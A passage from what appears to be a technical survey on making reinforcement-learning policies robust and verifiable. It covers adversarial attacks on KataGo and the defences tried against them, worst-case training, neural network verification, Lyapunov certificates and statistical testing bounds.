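KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence in December 2022. They started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions that contained the dangerous pattern. Later networks no longer lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another adversary exploited a new weakness that did not involve rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which this network is already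 superhuman. The developers added positions from both attacks to training, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 network.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved defender. The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays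 at the level of the best humans.

The new adversaries beat all three, even when the defenders used 65,536 visits:

| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of new adversary | New adversary's compute, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | 0% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Low single digits | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

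The last compute figure is misleading because it includes the training of the original adversary, from which the new one started. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo. Training the new adversary to beat it took about 409 additional GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's own training compute.

All three adversaries in the table used variations on the ring pattern. The differences are subtle to a person, and Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur could defend against each variation virtually every time. The networks evidently learned to handle one variation without learning the general rule.

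The defences did make attacks take more compute. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the network from the nine rounds, without giving the adversary access to the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the defender's compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to generate them with less compute.

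### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because changing the architecture didn't remove it. An agent that plays only copies of itself may settle into habits that those games don't test. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so researchers had some reason to expect self-play to remove such habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock draws every game against itself, but a little exploration reveals that paper beats it. But in Go, the winning reply may be a long sequence of moves that look bad until the end, and ordinary exploration is unlikely to find it.

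A later experiment suggests that self-play isn't the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. They then had each network continue 24 games in which the ring pattern had already formed, playing each position 30 times against Wang and colleagues' adversary. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games.

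Such rings are probably rare in the games of both strong human players and copies of KataGo. If so, the cause is closer to the stairwell problem, in which training gives little weight to situations that seldom arise. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because people also see few of these rings and can still work out what to do. The networks fail to apply what they have learned about ordinary groups to unusual ones.

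The second network that Ju and colleagues trained alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and it lost only 24% of its games against the original adversary. This is an improvement, but nobody trained a new adversary against this network. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had also looked good before anyone trained new adversaries against them.

KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving its main training run to transformers in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, but results with the vision transformer give little reason to expect the change alone to remove the weakness.

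*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play terribly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. This was a remark, not a test, and nobody can check his further claim that the method would have beaten AlphaGo.

A more widely reported human victory over KataGo had little to do with adversarial play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. He started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, according to the account of the second game in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He won that game by protecting his lead with careful, conventional play. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo at ordinary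 Go, while an expert who knew its weakness had beaten an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Training for the worst case

Robust training changes the objective. Instead of maximising the average return, it looks for the policy with the best return in the worst environment of a chosen set U:

maximise over policies π: min J(π, e), over all environments e in U

J(π, e) is the expected return of policy π in environment e. The set of environments might include different floor conditions, different opponents, forces that push a robot, or small changes to its sensor readings.

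Suppose the engineer at the corridor knows only that the wet floor on the left traps the robot with a probability between 1% and 15%. Domain randomisation would draw a new probability for each training run. The average is 8%, so turning left is worth 0.92 on average. The dry route on the right is worth 0.9, so the policy learns to turn left. Robust training uses only the worst value in the range, 15%, at which turning left is worth 0.85, so the policy learns to turn right.

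This protection can lower a policy's reward. If the true probability is 5%, the robust policy earns 0.9 when it could have earned 0.95. Nine rounds of adversarial training seem to have similarly weakened the KataGo network's ordinary play. With equal search, the network lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network from which it had started, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk in advance.

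When values are stored in a table and the set of possible transition probabilities is suitable, an algorithm can find the worst case exactly by adding a minimum over that set to the Bellman equation. With neural networks, it has to search for the worst case, usually by following gradients or training an opponent. In 2017, for example, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots alongside a second agent that learned to apply disruptive forces to them. An algorithm can also search for the small change in sensor readings that most affects the policy's action, then train the policy to act well despite it.

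If the search misses the worst case, the policy will look more robust than it is. This happened in the nine rounds of Go training. Three of the intermediate networks seemed to resist their adversaries well, but the final adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Only a certified bound, which covers every case in the set, would rule out this mistake.

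Training against opponents that are more varied and take less compute to produce might help. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against a league of different agents. Both Go studies also mention a possible remedy in DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego with a method designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. DeepNash is model-free, unlike the Go program that failed, which has a perfect model of its game. Neither study tested whether DeepNash's method would work in Go.

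Choosing the set U is a modelling decision, even if the learner is model-free. Someone has to decide which floors, forces or opponents are possible, and the policy has no particular protection against anything else. In the corridor, the robust policy turns right because the engineer assumed the side passage is always dry. If a pipe bursts there, the robot gets stuck on every run, and the policy trained on the average does better because it turns left.

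If the engineer added a flooded passage to the set, the worst case for turning right would be 0, and the robust policy would turn left again, however unlikely the flood. If the set also included a complete flood on the left, both routes would have a worst case of 0, and robust training would not favor either route.

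## What can be proved about a trained policy?

Robust training can miss a policy's worst case, and only a proof that covers every input in a set can rule this out. A verifier searches for either such a proof or an input that violates the required property. The most mature verifiers check one decision at a time. Proofs about a whole run are much harder and require a description of the environment.

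### A single decision

Suppose the cleaning robot stands at the top of a staircase. Its network uses the readings of ten distance sensors to score the actions "forward", "left" and "right", and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Each reading may be wrong by up to two centimetres. The engineer wants to know whether any combination of readings within these limits makes "forward" score highest. Testing can't rule this out because there are infinitely many combinations.

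*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, states the problem in general form: given a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, is there an x in X for which f(x) is in Y? The answer doesn't depend on what happens after the robot moves, so engineers can find it with tools developed for other kinds of network, such as image classifiers.

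Someone still has to describe X. For ten distance sensors, a range for each is enough. For a camera, nobody can write down the set of all images that show a staircase, so researchers usually check very small changes to one image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-vision benchmark in which the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another of the competition's benchmarks, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller so the verifier can cover a range of positions and headings instead of a range of pixel values. The proof then holds only for images the generator can produce.

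### Two neurons by hand

Most networks that people verify consist of ReLU neurons. The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two such neurons:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Let x be the robot's distance from the centre line of its corridor, between −1 and 1, and let y be the power it sends to its steering motor. The motor overheats if y exceeds 1.5. The network computes y = |x|, so y never exceeds 1 and the motor does not overheat. A verifier has to prove this without being given the formula y = |x|.

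The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each neuron in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This range extends past 1.5, so the method can't prove safety. It hasn't found an unsafe input either, because no x makes y equal 2. The first neuron outputs 1 only if x is 1, and the second only if x is −1, but the method treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently.

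Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the first outputs x, which is also at most 1, and the second outputs 0. In both halves y is at most 1, so the property holds over the whole range.

### Why the splits multiply

Each ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with its input passing through unchanged. A verifier that has to consider both possibilities may face about a million cases for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. The real number is usually far smaller, because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small set of inputs, and the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bounds are good enough.

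In the worst case, however, no known method avoids exponential growth. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for all networks would also give fast methods for a large class of difficult problems. One of them is 3-SAT, the task of making each variable true or false so that clauses such as "a or b or not c" all hold.

Such a formula is easy to turn into a network whose inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron relu(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if c is true and both a and b are false, which is the only way to violate the clause, and 0 otherwise. With one neuron for each clause and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1, the clause neurons can add up to 0 only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that determines whether they can has therefore determined whether the formula has a solution.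 The competition includes 100 such problems. Their answers are known in advance, so they also expose bugs in the verifiers.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that any particular policy will be hard to verify. Trained policies don't usually encode the kind of logic problem used to prove hardness.

### Tighter bounds

The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, tries to avoid splitting for as long as possible. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of giving it a range. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons of the steering network gives:

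y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, which proves the property without any splits. The lines preserve the information that both neurons depend on the same input.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a neuron, but some slopes give much tighter bounds on y than others. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel again and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The tool adjusts the slopes by following gradients, much as training adjusts weights.

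α,β-CROWN typically looks for a counterexample first, then bounds the whole input set at once, and splits the set into pieces only if neither step gives an answer. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown". This happened in 5% of 60,000 checks on image classifiers, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds, even though the networks had been trained with methods meant to make them provably robust. For one of the six networks, the figure was 14%.

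A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of it. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a case very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on the rounding. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

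### The aircraft networks

The best-known benchmark for verifying decision-making networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for different turns. One property requires that the network never advise that no turn is needed when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

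When Katz and colleagues introduced these checks, they took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample shows that a network violates one of the listed properties, but not that two aircraft would collide, because each check covers only one piece of advice.

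ACAS Xu is weaker evidence about model-free learning than it may seem, because its policy came from an explicit model. Its designers described encounters between aircraft as an MDP and computed the best advice by dynamic programming, the family of planning methods that includes value iteration. This produced a very large table, and in 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained networks to reproduce it in less memory, so the networks learned from correct answers. The policy's origin makes no difference to the single-step question, which depends only on the weights and the property. But the designers already had a model for studying what happens after each piece of advice, which someone who trains a policy by trial and error may not have.

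### Mapping the unsafe inputs

An engineer can't tell from a single counterexample how much of the input set is unsafe. The survey therefore covers methods that find all the inputs for which a policy chooses a forbidden action, as well as methods that look for only one. It classifies methods by whether they prove a property or estimate a probability, whether they consider one decision or many, and how strong their guarantees are.

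Exact mapping is even harder than finding one counterexample. The survey compares an exact method with three approximate ones on small networks for four tasks. Each entry in the table gives the running time and the share of the unsafe region that the method found:

| Task | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions by climbing or descending | 6,352 s (100%) | 12.8 s (90.8%) | 0.65 s (90.5%) | 0.3 s (90.5%) |
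| Cart-pole | – | 32.4 s (75.5%) | 2 s (76.5%) | 4.5 s (76.8%) |
| Lunar lander | – | 85.4 s (75.1%) | 12.2 s (76.5%) | 59 s (75.6%) |
| Rejoining a formation of aircraft | – | 656 s (78.7%) | 260 s (85.0%) | 66 s (90.1%) |

PREMAP uses bounds, and the two ProVe methods use sampling. On the first task, sampling was about 10,000 to 20,000 times as fast as the exact method but missed nearly a tenth of the unsafe region. An engineer can use such a map of the unsafe region to decide where the policy needs more training. The map can't certify the rest of the input set, because the method may have missed unsafe inputs there.

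A company could easily wait 6,352 seconds, which is less than two hours, before putting a policy to use. A more serious problem is that exact methods run out of memory on larger networks because they break the unsafe region into so many pieces.

### Many decisions in a row

Suppose the robot steers with the command u = −0.5x, which halves its distance x from the centre line at every step. If new wheels make each command move the robot five times as far, the next distance becomes x + 5u = −1.5x, and the robot swings further from the line with every step until it hits a wall.

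The network is the same in both cases, and every single-step proof about it still holds. Analyzing the weights alone therefore can't show whether the robot stays near the line. The verifier also needs the environment's dynamics, a function f that gives the next state as x′ = f(x, u). Model-free training doesn't produce this function. Each recorded step gives the value of f at one point, but a proof has to cover every point.

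If an engineer can supply the equations, a verifier can use reachability analysis, as in the proofs about tree policies. This method follows a whole set of possible states from step to step. The result covers only the steps the verifier has calculated.

Loose bounds do much more harm over many steps than in a single step. If the robot has its original wheels and starts anywhere between −1 and 1, its command is between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds these two ranges as if they were independent, and puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the range is about ±58, although the robot is within 0.001 of the line. Linear bounds would keep track of how the command u depends on the position x, and give the next position as exactly 0.5x. With a real network and nonlinear equations of motion, even linear bounds are somewhat too wide at each step, and the excess accumulates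 over longer runs.

Properties of whole runs can also be more complicated than "never touch the wall". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter a conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at some point. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The verifier has to track the robot's progress on each requirement as well as its position. Tracking ten independent yes-or-no conditions can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

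### Proving that a robot settles

To prove that a system settles at a target and stays there, control engineers look for a Lyapunov function, V. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. For the robot that halves its distance x from the line at each step, V(x) = x² works. After one step, V is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a quarter of its previous value. This proves, without simulation, that the robot approaches the line from any starting point.

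With a neural policy π, V is often a neural network too, and a verifier has to check it over a whole range of states. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the engineer chooses a box of states around the target, a limit ρ and a rate κ. For every state x in the box, with next state x′ = f(x, π(x)), at least one of these must hold:

1. V(x) ≥ ρ.
2. x′ is in the box, and V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

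States in the box where V is below ρ form the certified region. A system that starts there can't leave, because its next state x′ is still in the box and has a smaller V. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system approaches the target. Without the requirement that x′ stay in the box, V might decrease while the system moves to a place where nobody has checked the policy. States outside the certified region may also be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them.

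The verifier has to bound a function that combines V, f and π, which α,β-CROWN treats like any other network. Without f, the verifier can't check the second condition.

Model-free learning offers a natural candidate for the Lyapunov function V, which is a critic that predicts the total remaining cost. If every step taken before the system reaches the target has a positive cost and there is no discounting, the true total falls at each step by the cost of that step. But the critic only approximates this total, and V has to decrease in every state, not just on average. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name as an open problem whether a Lyapunov certificate remains valid when a network approximates it and when conditions change.

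Researchers who want a complete proof therefore tend to design the policy and V together, using the equations from the start. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train a network to imitate a linear controller calculated from the equations, then train V for this controller, and finally train both together, adding training states where V fails to decrease. Some of their designs for V are positive away from the target by construction, so only the decrease remains to be verified. The verifier divides the range of states into cells and checks each one.

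The decrease becomes too small to check reliably very close to the target, so they leave out a small neighbourhood there. Under suitable conditions, the proof then shows that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. Such results show that neural controllers can have strong guarantees, but we can conclude little from them about verifying a policy after training it only for reward.

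### How large a system?

Closed-loop verification has no standard benchmarks, according to the survey, so there is no agreed record for the largest system verified. A problem set from the 2026 competition gives an idea of the scale, with nine control tasks that have two to six state variables each. Its certificates are related to Lyapunov functions, but they show that a system stays within safe limits, not that it settles. Three tools resolved all 12 checks, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

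Another benchmark task is to prove stability for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's six state variables are two position coordinates, its tilt, and the rate of change of each. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, so a proof strictly applies to that network and not to the drone.

The walking robots have far more variables. ANYmal has 12 joints, whose angles and speeds make 24 variables before counting the movement of its body. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives a million cells for the drone and 10²⁴ for ANYmal's joints. Verifiers split only where they need to, so these figures overstate the work, but it still grows steeply with the number of variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verified its certificates faster by running the splits on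 a graphics processor, but still describes very large systems as a fundamental challenge.

Replacing the network with a decision tree doesn't remove this obstacle, since the tree verifier often ran out of memory even on cart-pole.

### Training policies that are easier to verify

Training can make the later proof easier. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) modified a model-free actor-critic algorithm to do this. Their method passes the set of all readings within a distance ε of the true state through the policy, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses one bad input at a time. It then calculates a region that contains every action the policy might choose for those readings, and the agent carries out the action at the centre of this region. Training maximises reward as usual, but with an added penalty that grows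 with the logarithm of the region's width.

In the corridor, the policies u = −0.5x and u = −1.5x both halve the robot's distance from the line at each step when there is no sensor error, though the second overshoots the line each time. If the sensor may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the first policy's possible commands span 0.1 and the second's span 0.3, so the penalty favours the first.

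Wendl and colleagues tried the method on four tasks, including a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and simulated drones, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They could verify the resulting policies for sensor errors up to nine times as large as with standard or adversarial training. The time needed to verify a navigation policy changed as well:

| Verifier | Standard training | Set-based training |
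|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 4 s |
| NNV | Could not verify | 1,903 s |

Adversarial training made policies more robust to the kind of attack they had trained against, but their provable worst-case performance was no better than with standard training. A verifier's bound is cautious, so a policy can get a poor one either because it is fragile or because it is hard to analyse. The factor of nine therefore measures how much more the tools could prove, which is not quite the same as how much more error the policies could withstand.

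In a task of controlling a drone's height, the method's most robust version flew more slowly and reached its goal later. On the same task, the simpler of the two variants took about 1.75 times as long to train as the standard algorithm, and the other took five times as long.

These experiments show that a policy can learn without a model and still get a closed-loop guarantee, as long as someone supplies the equations afterwards. For many popular tasks, nobody can yet supply them in a form that the verifiers accept. Wendl and colleagues also trained a policy for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, but existing tools can't handle the simulator's dynamics, so they could only test it with attacks. Even a successful proof holds only for the equations, so it doesn't cover a real drone that behaves differently from them.

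### Memory, teams and transformers

Most of these methods assume a policy that reacts only to its present input. A recurrent policy also depends on its memory, so the verifier has to check whether any memory that a real history could produce leads to a forbidden action. The usual bounds also include memories that no history could produce. For instance, they might include a memory of having just passed two doors at opposite ends of the building. The verifier may then report failures that can never happen. According to the survey, existing methods either reduce the memory to a limited number of states or assume that the environment's dynamics are known, and the computation they require can grow exponentially with the size of the memory or the length of the run.

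For teams of cooperating agents, the survey proposes checking each agent separately and counting the team as unsafe if any agent can violate the property. It does not settle when these separate checks are enough. They could miss a collision between two cleaning robots that can each enter a narrow doorway safely alone but not together.

Transformers are difficult for a different reason. They multiply internal values by one another and pass them through curved functions, and linear bounds enclose these operations less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. Transformers can also respond to histories of any length. The two transformers in the competition's image-classification benchmark have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers simplified them to make verification feasible, and the checks allow each colour value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

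## What can sampling and testing guarantee?

Testing requires only a way to run the policy and recognise a failure. It doesn't need the network's weights, as verification does, or the equations for the environment that verification also needs to cover whole runs. Testing therefore suits model-free learning, which also relies on sampled outcomes, and it works for networks of any size. But it can only show that failures are probably rare, and showing that they are rarer takes more tests.

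### The rule of three

Suppose the cleaning robot completes n test runs without a failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, and smaller for any larger p. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a policy completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000 runs. That limit may be too weak to be useful. A policy that falls down the stairs once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing the same test.

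If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to reach the same conclusion. If the engineers retrain the policy to correct the failure, they need another 3,000 clean runs, because the retrained policy is a new policy. Testing many policies and keeping one that passes also weakens the result. If a team tests 20 policies that each fail once in 1,000 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

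### A billion hours

Civil aviation's target for airliners is at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

A simulator could provide that many hours. Gigaflow's agents drove for 9,500 simulated years in under ten days, so at the same rate eight GPUs could simulate 342,000 years in less than a year. But the limit would apply only to the simulated world. To rely on it on real roads, engineers would have to know that the simulator includes every hazard that causes a crash at least once in a billion hours, which they can't learn from simulated testing.

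### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. A limit measured in one building may not hold in another where the stairwell hazard is more common. An opponent who searches for weaknesses changes the conditions even more, as KataGo's losses showed.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 runs in each of 30 furniture layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the robot falls. Repeating a layout then adds no information, so the tester effectively has 30 tests and can only conclude that the robot falls in fewer than about 10% of layouts.

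Finally, the policy must stay the same. Because all states share the network's weights, training that corrects one mistake can introduce another elsewhere. Strictly, the count restarts after every update, so a policy that keeps learning after deployment never builds up a valid record.

The same statistics apply to evidence from real use. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has covered 270 million miles. Injury crashes are common enough to measure well over that distance, but deaths are rarer. If the fleet had caused no deaths, the rule of three would put its death rate below one per 90 million miles. US roads have had roughly one death per 80 to 90 million miles in recent years, so even this record would barely show that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver.

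The taxis' failures wouldn't be independent either, because cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place.

### Testing with added noise

An ordinary test result doesn't apply if someone tampers with the robot's sensors, because the conditions no longer match those tested. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to extend a test result to such attacks. Their agent adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every number it observes before passing it to the policy, both in testing and in use.

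The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode. To find how much an attack uses, one squares every change to every observation, adds the squares and takes the square root. With a budget of 1, the attacker could change one reading once by 1, or by 0.1 in each of 100 steps.

Suppose the noisy agent reaches a target return with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Kumar and colleagues proved that under any attack within the budget:

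probability of reaching the target ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. With a budget equal to the noise level, the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.645), or 0.74. With twice that budget it is Φ(−0.355), or 0.36:

| Budget relative to noise (B/σ) | Guarantee if p = 0.95 | Guarantee if p = 0.999 |
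|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The formula describes the worst possible task, in which success depends on a single noisy number staying below a threshold. The attacker's best strategy in this task is to use the whole budget to push that number up. The proof shows that no attack on any other task can do more harm, even if the attacker reacts to everything the agent has seen and done so far. Because this task exists, nobody can improve the bound without assuming something about the task the agent faces.

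The tester has to estimate p from noisy episodes, so the estimate needs a safety margin. With 10,000 episodes, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the estimate is off by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the agent would have to succeed in about 96.4% of the episodes to justify a p of 0.95.

The same formula gives a lower bound on the average return. Suppose an agent never scores below zero, and scores at least 100 points with probability 0.95 and at least 200 with probability 0.8. Without an attack, its average is at least 0.95 × 100 + 0.8 × 100 = 175. An attack with a budget equal to the noise level lowers the guaranteed probabilities to 0.74 and 0.44, so the average is still at least 118.

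Ruling out rare failures takes even more runs when the agent may be attacked. To guarantee that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs under an attack with a budget equal to the noise level, we must show that it fails no more than about once in 46,000 runs without an attack. By the rule of three, this takes about 139,000 attack-free runs with no failures, instead of the 3,000 needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 without an attack.

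### Why long episodes are a problem

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on cart-pole, mountain car and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. On cart-pole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agents' guaranteed returns were higher than what undefended agents earned under attack.

The guarantee was too weak to be useful for a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has scored 21 points. The formula has to cover tasks in which one early change ruins everything that follows. In Pong, however, each point depends only slightly on the one before, so an attacker has to keep using up budget. Attacking 25 points takes five times (the square root of 25) the budget of attacking one, but the agent can't tolerate five times as much noise.

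Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty in *CROP* with a different kind of attacker, who may change every observation by up to ε. Over H steps, these changes can total ε√H. If ε is a tenth of the noise level, the total reaches the noise level after 100 steps, and the median return under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of returns without an attack. After 400 steps, the guarantee falls to about the 2nd percentile.

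CROP can also certify single actions. It averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of an observation, then calculates how far the observation can change without changing the agent's choice. If values range from 0 to 1 and the two best actions average 0.8 and 0.5, the best action stays the same for any change smaller than 0.42σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A larger σ raises this limit directly, but it also tends to bring the two averages closer together, which lowers the limit, so the best noise level depends on the task.

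In deterministic environments, CROP uses these limits to search every trajectory that an attacker could cause, and reports the lowest return. This search needs a simulator that can be reset, which plain testing doesn't need.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to agents from nine training methods. They could certify much more on Freeway than on Pong, where the search gave a guarantee above zero only for small attacks and low noise. Some agents did equally well under real attacks but had very different guarantees. An agent's true worst case lies between its guarantee and its result under attack.

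Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (*ReCePS*, 2023) later obtained tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of returns. They also extended the method to attackers who change the agent's actions.

### Training for a better guarantee

Researchers usually prepare an agent for smoothing by training it with the same noise it will face in use. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, also trained the network to widen the gap between its two highest Q-values, so that noise or an attack is less likely to change the action. Doing this directly made the network overestimate Q-values, so they trained a second network in the usual way and had the first imitate its choices while widening the gap.

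They tested CAMP on cart-pole, a highway-driving task and three Atari games (Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist), with 10,000 noisy episodes for each certificate. The largest gain was on a version of cart-pole where the agent sees five successive observations. With a noise level of 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains were clear on the highway task but smaller on the Atari games. Training took about twice as long on most tasks, and CAMP works only for agents that choose from a list of actions.

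CAMP raises the guaranteed return, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for smoothed policies still falls rapidly to zero as the budget grows. The budgets on image tasks are also small. In Pong, CAMP's advantage was most noticeable for budgets up to about 64 grey levels out of 255. Spreading that whole budget evenly over one image of 84 × 84 pixels would change each pixel by less than one grey level and leave nothing for the rest of the game.

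The noise used for smoothing lowers success even without attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing at a noise level of 0.10 reduced success without attacks to about 65% for all the policies it compared. The paper therefore recommends using the policy without the noise, but the certificate doesn't apply to that policy.

Most of these certificates concern the average return, which can hide a rare disaster. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, derived bounds for a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. For a return G and a negative number β, it is:

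(1/β) × log( average of exp(βG) )

With β = −0.1, the fast policy at the stairwell scores −11.3 and the careful one 0.98, although the fast one has the higher average return. In the experiments, policies trained to avoid risk generally had better guarantees than policies trained to maximize average return, especially against large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the guarantees worse because the policies became overly conservative.

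All these methods protect against false observations, but not against a floor that is actually wet or an opponent's unusual move that the agent sees correctly.

### What aviation rules accept

Statistical testing alone won't satisfy aviation regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that a learned component is stable and robust in all the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that no finite set of tests can show this for a large range of inputs.

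Testing can be complete if the inputs form a finite list. Christensen and colleagues tested networks this way for two simplified collision-avoidance systems from the same family as ACAS Xu. They compared a network's advice with the original table at every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. Their best designs got at least 97% of entries right before correction and matched the table everywhere on the grid with the stored answers.

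This guarantee doesn't cover situations between grid points, and it requires a table of correct answers, which model-free training doesn't provide.

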